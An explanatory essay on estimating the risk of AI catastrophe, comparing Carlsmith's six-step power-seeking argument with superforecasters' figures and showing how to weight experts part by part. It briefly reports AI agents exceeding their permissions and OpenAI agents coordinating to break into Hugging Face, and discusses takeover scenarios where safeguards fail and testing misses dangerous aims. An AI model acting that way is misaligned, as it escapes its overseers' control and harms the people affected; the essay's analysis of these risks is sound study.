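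People can measure some parts of the argument about AI catastrophe, such as whether models are becoming more capable and whether agents exceed their permissions. But no one has tested how systems behave when people can no longer stop them, and an argument can't be much more reliable than its least reliable necessary step.

A very high credence in catastrophe is difficult to justify. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn, someone who is 95% sure of it has to be about 99% sure of each one, given the ones before it. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is only 33%. People who are very worried reply that there are many routes to disaster and any one of them is enough. Five independent routes with a 45% chance each would also give a 95% chance of catastrophe. But the routes are unlikely to be independent, since making AI systems trustworthy would close several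 of them at once.

Sempere leans toward the view that several things must all go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, but he also distrusts long arguments built from imprecise concepts. He compares them with the case for replacing other taxes with a land value tax, where the reasoning looks airtight until someone has to measure what land is worth without its buildings. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but he doesn't think this shows that the systems of the next few years will be. An argument can justify confidence about the long run while leaving the date, and how much warning people will get, very uncertain.

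A very low credence is even more sensitive to mistakes in the argument behind it:

overall risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument unsound) × risk if unsound.

Suppose a dissenter has an argument that the risk is one in a million, is 99% sure the argument is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. The dissenter's overall estimate should then be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the argument's figure. To stay close to one in a million, the dissenter would need to be 99.99% sure. By contrast, someone who has an argument that the risk is 95%, is only 80% sure of it, and would otherwise say 10% still ends up at 78%.

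Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote Nick Bostrom making the general point, object that we can't use a model to work out how likely it is to be wrong, so any estimate of that likelihood is a guess. They are right, but leaving out the chance of error amounts to guessing that it is zero.

### Choosing what to do without agreeing on the risk

People often treat a credence and a policy as one package, so that anyone worried must want a pause and anyone calm must oppose regulation. A simple calculation separates them. If a precaution costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above

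C / (r × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is 10,000 units. A precaution that sacrifices 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above one in 1,000. A pause that sacrifices 500 units and removes half the risk is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. People who put the probability at 3% and 40% should then agree on the precaution, and need to settle their disagreement only if they are considering the pause. The dissenter who puts it at one in a million would reject both. The calculation stops being useful if *L* includes every person who might ever live, because then almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager.

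If a decision has to be made today, a credence that could easily change still counts in full, though its instability affects the value of waiting. Lewis notes that if a decision depends heavily on a rough guess, improving the guess may be worth a lot of effort, but if nobody can improve it, people should act on the best number they have. Waiting to learn more about AI makes sense only if the evidence will arrive before the danger does, and Christiano doubts that it will.

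The probability also depends on what people do. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers imagines that astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone is sure that a mission will deflect it. The chance of extinction is then close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Similarly, if a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a low probability because they expect governments to step in, that forecast is not a reason for governments to stay out. Christiano's figures are more useful than most because he says what he assumes about the speed of development.

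Some of his proposals depend more on the size of the risk than others. Constantin reports that he wants AI companies to improve their security, because "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company has good reasons to protect its most valuable software from thieves even if the risk of a takeover is one in a million. He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough, which he thinks would take months, perhaps a year. That pause would be expensive, and much harder to defend to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% than to someone who puts it at 10%.

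## Setting a weight for each part of the question

AI researchers know a lot about how fast AI is improving and much less about how governments behave in an emergency, but an estimate of catastrophe depends on both. Anyone who gives the researchers' final figure a single weight is trusting them equally on the two subjects. Since feedback differs from part to part, a reader can set a separate weight for each part:

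1. Split the catastrophe into events that would all have to happen, and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
2. For each part, decide who is most likely to know the answer, before looking at what they say.
3. Give their estimate a weight that depends on how much feedback they have had on that part, or on questions close to it.
4. Average your estimate with theirs on each part, in log-odds, then multiply the results together.
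5. Repeat the calculation with other weights to see which of them change the answer.

### Carlsmith's six parts

Joe Carlsmith published a widely discussed split of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers AI systems that make plans to reach their objectives, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as hacking or scientific research. He estimates the chance that, before the end of 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have.

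In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six parts to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Part, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
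| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three parts, where their estimates multiply to 42% and his to 21%. On the other three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%, about fifty times as much. People can already get some feedback on whether companies can build such systems, whether they want to, and whether unsafe ones pass tests, but nobody has had any on whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a loss of human control. Carlsmith himself was unsure about that step. He equated a trillion dollars of damage with about six Hurricane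 Katrinas, which is very far from humans losing control.

The last part is a question about values. Carlsmith thinks it is largely philosophical, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95%, while keeping their other figures, raises their total from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Carlsmith treated all his numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high figures for the parts, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%, but he gave only the new total, so readers couldn't tell which parts had changed. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, this time without a date. Anyone using his split now should probably raise the 65%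 first, because AI has advanced much faster since 2021 than most forecasters expected.

### Finding the experts on each part

It helps to separate the parts of the question that get different amounts of feedback. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers nearly the same argument as Carlsmith but treats "situational awareness" as a separate claim, meaning that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Evaluators have since learned a good deal about this. A reader who considers the claim separately can defer to evaluators on situational awareness without also deferring to them on how much power a system would seek.

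The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI researchers are the right people to ask about much of this. In *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), he points out that national security specialists deal with serious dangers all the time and study how destructive acts spread through a society. He hadn't seen many of them resign to warn about AI.

Their silence in 2023 is weak evidence, because many of them had probably never studied AI and a worried official has good reasons to stay in the job. But Cowen is right that different parts of the question need different experts. Someone who has spent a career protecting power grids may know more than an AI researcher about whether an attack on a grid would spread.

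Cowen also argues that people's views on AI rest mostly on prior assumptions. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that intelligence matters less in human affairs than AI's critics suppose, and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He says the critics assume, among other things, that future AIs will coordinate fairly easily. He then asks who has the expertise to judge which set of assumptions is more realistic.

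For some of these assumptions, there may be no such experts. Others can be partly checked. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had communicated and worked together beforehand, which is some evidence that coordination isn't very hard for them.

History also offers some evidence of how societies respond to a first disaster. In an exchange published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bets that governments still won't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this fairly compelling, but he replies that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are instructive too. He expects an AI disaster that killed millions to bring research bans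 and intense international cooperation. Historians of regulation seem better placed than either man to judge which comparison is closer.

### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: AI becomes capable enough to cause one, it has dangerous aims that testing misses, and the safeguards then fail. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part | Experts | Reader | Experts' weight | Combined |
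|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 40% | 0.9 | 77% |
| Dangerous aims | 30% | 70% | 0.6 | 46% |
| Safeguards fail | 20% | 70% | 0.5 | 43% |
| Product | 4.8% | 19.6% | | 15% |

On each part, the reader calculates

combined log-odds = *w* × experts' log-odds + (1 − *w*) × reader's log-odds,

where *w* is the experts' weight. For capability, 80% is 1.39 in log-odds and 40% is −0.41. The average is therefore 0.9 × 1.39 + 0.1 × (−0.41) = 1.21, which converts back to 77%.

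The experts get a weight of 0.9 on capability because they find out within weeks or months how good new models are. They get 0.6 on aims because tests catch some dangerous models, but nobody knows how many they miss. The two sides count equally on safeguards because nobody has seen people try to contain a system that can resist them. The experts' weights on aims and safeguards could be higher if a good record on capability carried over to them, but studies in other fields support only modest carry-over.

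If the reader ignores the parts and averages the two totals equally in log-odds, the answer is 10% instead of 15%, partly because this gives the reader's 40% on capability as much weight as the experts' 80%, although the experts are much better judges of it. The reader had been reassured mainly by doubts about capability, and weighting each part separately removes most of that reassurance.

But better use of feedback accounts for less than half of the difference. A weight of 0.5 on every part already gives 13%. The experts' total is low because they expect harmless aims and working safeguards, while the reader's is low because of doubts about capability. Averaging part by part raises each side's low figures before they are multiplied, which averaging the totals doesn't do. If the reader averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead of their log-odds, the order wouldn't matter, and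 equal weights would give about 10% either way. So roughly three of the five extra percentage points depend on the choice of averaging rule, which has nothing to do with AI. A reader should do the calculation both ways and not read much into a difference this small.

Swapping the two sides' figures for aims and safeguards makes the reader the less alarmed side. The experts' total becomes 39% and the reader's 2.4%, and the same weights give about 18%. This reader has to move much further than the alarmed reader did, because the experts are now more worried about all three parts. In the original example, the experts' view raised the reader's figure for capability and lowered the other two, so the changes partly cancelled out.

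### Changing the weights

| Experts' weights on capability, aims and safeguards | Alarmed reader, starting at 19.6% | Calm reader, starting at 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 13% | 16% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 8% | 29% |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 27% | 9% |

The weight on capability is the easiest to justify, but changing it from 0.9 to 0.6 makes little difference. There is far less evidence for the weights on aims and safeguards, and changing them can more than triple the answer. The alarmed reader might therefore say "about 15%, but anything from 8% to 27% would be reasonable".

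The alarmed reader's 27% is correct, even though it is higher than either side's total. This reader thought that a capable AI would probably be dangerous and hard to stop, and was reassured mainly by doubting that anyone would build one. If the experts convince this reader that AI will be capable, but of little else, the reader should become more worried.

### Borrowing authority from a part that people can test

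An AI company's chief scientist who has correctly forecast several years of progress may deserve a weight of 0.9 on capability. If the alarmed reader also gives that scientist 0.9 on aims and safeguards, the reader's answer falls from 15% to 6% because of a record that covers only capability. People who follow dissenters can make the same mistake with Daniel Kokotajlo's good record on AI progress.

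One way to notice this is to write next to each weight a result that could have shown the expert was wrong about that part. If the same benchmark appears next to capability, aims and safeguards, it can justify only the weight on capability.

Carlsmith raises this problem about the superforecasters, whose record on long-range questions is less proven. This is one reason he doesn't move far toward their estimate. Another is that he read their written arguments and wasn't persuaded. But he admits that much depends on how heavily to weigh each consideration, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing. If so, their estimates could be better than their arguments, and finding the arguments weak isn't enough reason to ignore the estimates.

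### Treating linked parts as independent

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% each implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

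Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to describe an error he thinks is common. People list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply, and get a number that is far too small. He says this happens because people fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened, forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable. More likely, Silver went wrong by assuming that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only even odds at each of the next two.

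The same mistake can creep into the invented example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI developers are careful. If they are, the chance of dangerous aims is 10% and the chance that safeguards fail is 5%. If they are careless, the figures are 50% and 35%. The averages are then 30% and 20%, the same as the experts' figures, and multiplying them gives 6%. But the true chance that both things happen is

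0.5 × (0.10 × 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.50 × 0.35) = 9%.

Dangerous aims that slipped through testing would be a sign that the developers were careless, so an expert who took that into account would put the chance of the safeguards failing at 30%, not 20%. With an 80% chance of sufficient capability, this raises the total from 4.8% to 7.2%.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that something like this happens in practice. When asked directly for the chance that all six parts were true, they gave 1%, five times the product of their median answers to the separate parts. Some of that gap may arise because those medians don't all come from the same person.

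Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes further than his evidence. His other main example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that he did make each figure conditional on the earlier ones. He agrees that this is hard to do fully, but thinks the method is generally useful. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will get through each step of becoming a customer, and he says it works much better than guessing the final rate. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, commented on Yudkowsky's post that the tournament's top forecasters used the method all the time.

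Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A direct guess can hide how much has to happen, and a long list can exaggerate it. When several parts share a cause, he recommends making that cause a separate part. In Trump's case, the cause might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, it might be very fast progress or general incompetence in government. Someone who prefers to keep the original parts can imagine reading in the news that the earlier ones have happened, and ask what else would probably be true then.

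### Choosing the split to suit the answer

People who want to seem reasonable often stay near 50% on anything uncertain. Soares points out that an argument with *n* steps will then give a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He suspects that this explains much of Carlsmith's 5%. Soares's own figures for a three-step version multiply to 77%, and his quick figures for the six-step version multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the same error.

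Carlsmith's figures for the three-step version are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent. He thinks three steps are close to the minimum, since somebody has to build the AI, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail.

A person can also get a low chance of *survival* by listing what survival requires and multiplying the probabilities. In Soares's illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the related objection that Carlsmith's breakdown focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, when people need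 to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may make everyone's estimates of the risk too low.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative routes can inflate a risk estimate in the same way, because their modest chances add up.

A useful check is to estimate the probability of catastrophe from what catastrophe requires and the probability of survival from what survival requires, then see whether they add up to 100%. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's illustration would leave more than 70% unaccounted for, so at least one of the lists must be wrong. Another check is to merge two parts of a list, or divide one, and estimate again. If the answer changes a lot, the estimate depends on how the person drew up the list.

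### Citing missing feedback only against the other side

Experts have never tested safeguards against a system that could resist them, which is an equally good reason to be less sure of the experts' 20% and of an alarmed reader's 70%. To justify cutting the experts' weight to 0.2, the reader would need evidence that their own judgment is better than the experts'. Cowen asks who the experts on prior assumptions are, and that question applies as much to his own optimistic assumptions as to his critics' pessimistic ones.

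Carlsmith reasons that if the superforecasters had given higher figures than his, he would have become more confident in his own view or more worried, so their lower figures should make him at least somewhat less confident or worried. The shift may be small, since he had probably expected them to be less worried than he was, but he would be inconsistent if he counted their opinion only when it agreed with his.

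The table of weights shows how far a person can shift the answer by choosing weights after seeing the experts' figures. Someone who wants a high answer can set the experts' weights on aims and safeguards at 0.3 and 0.2 when the experts are calm, which gives 27%, and at 0.8 on both when they are alarmed, which gives 29%. Someone who wants a low answer can do the opposite and get 8% or 9%. To prevent this, people can write down their weights before they look at the experts' figures, and keep them only if they would accept the same weights with the two sides' figures swapped.
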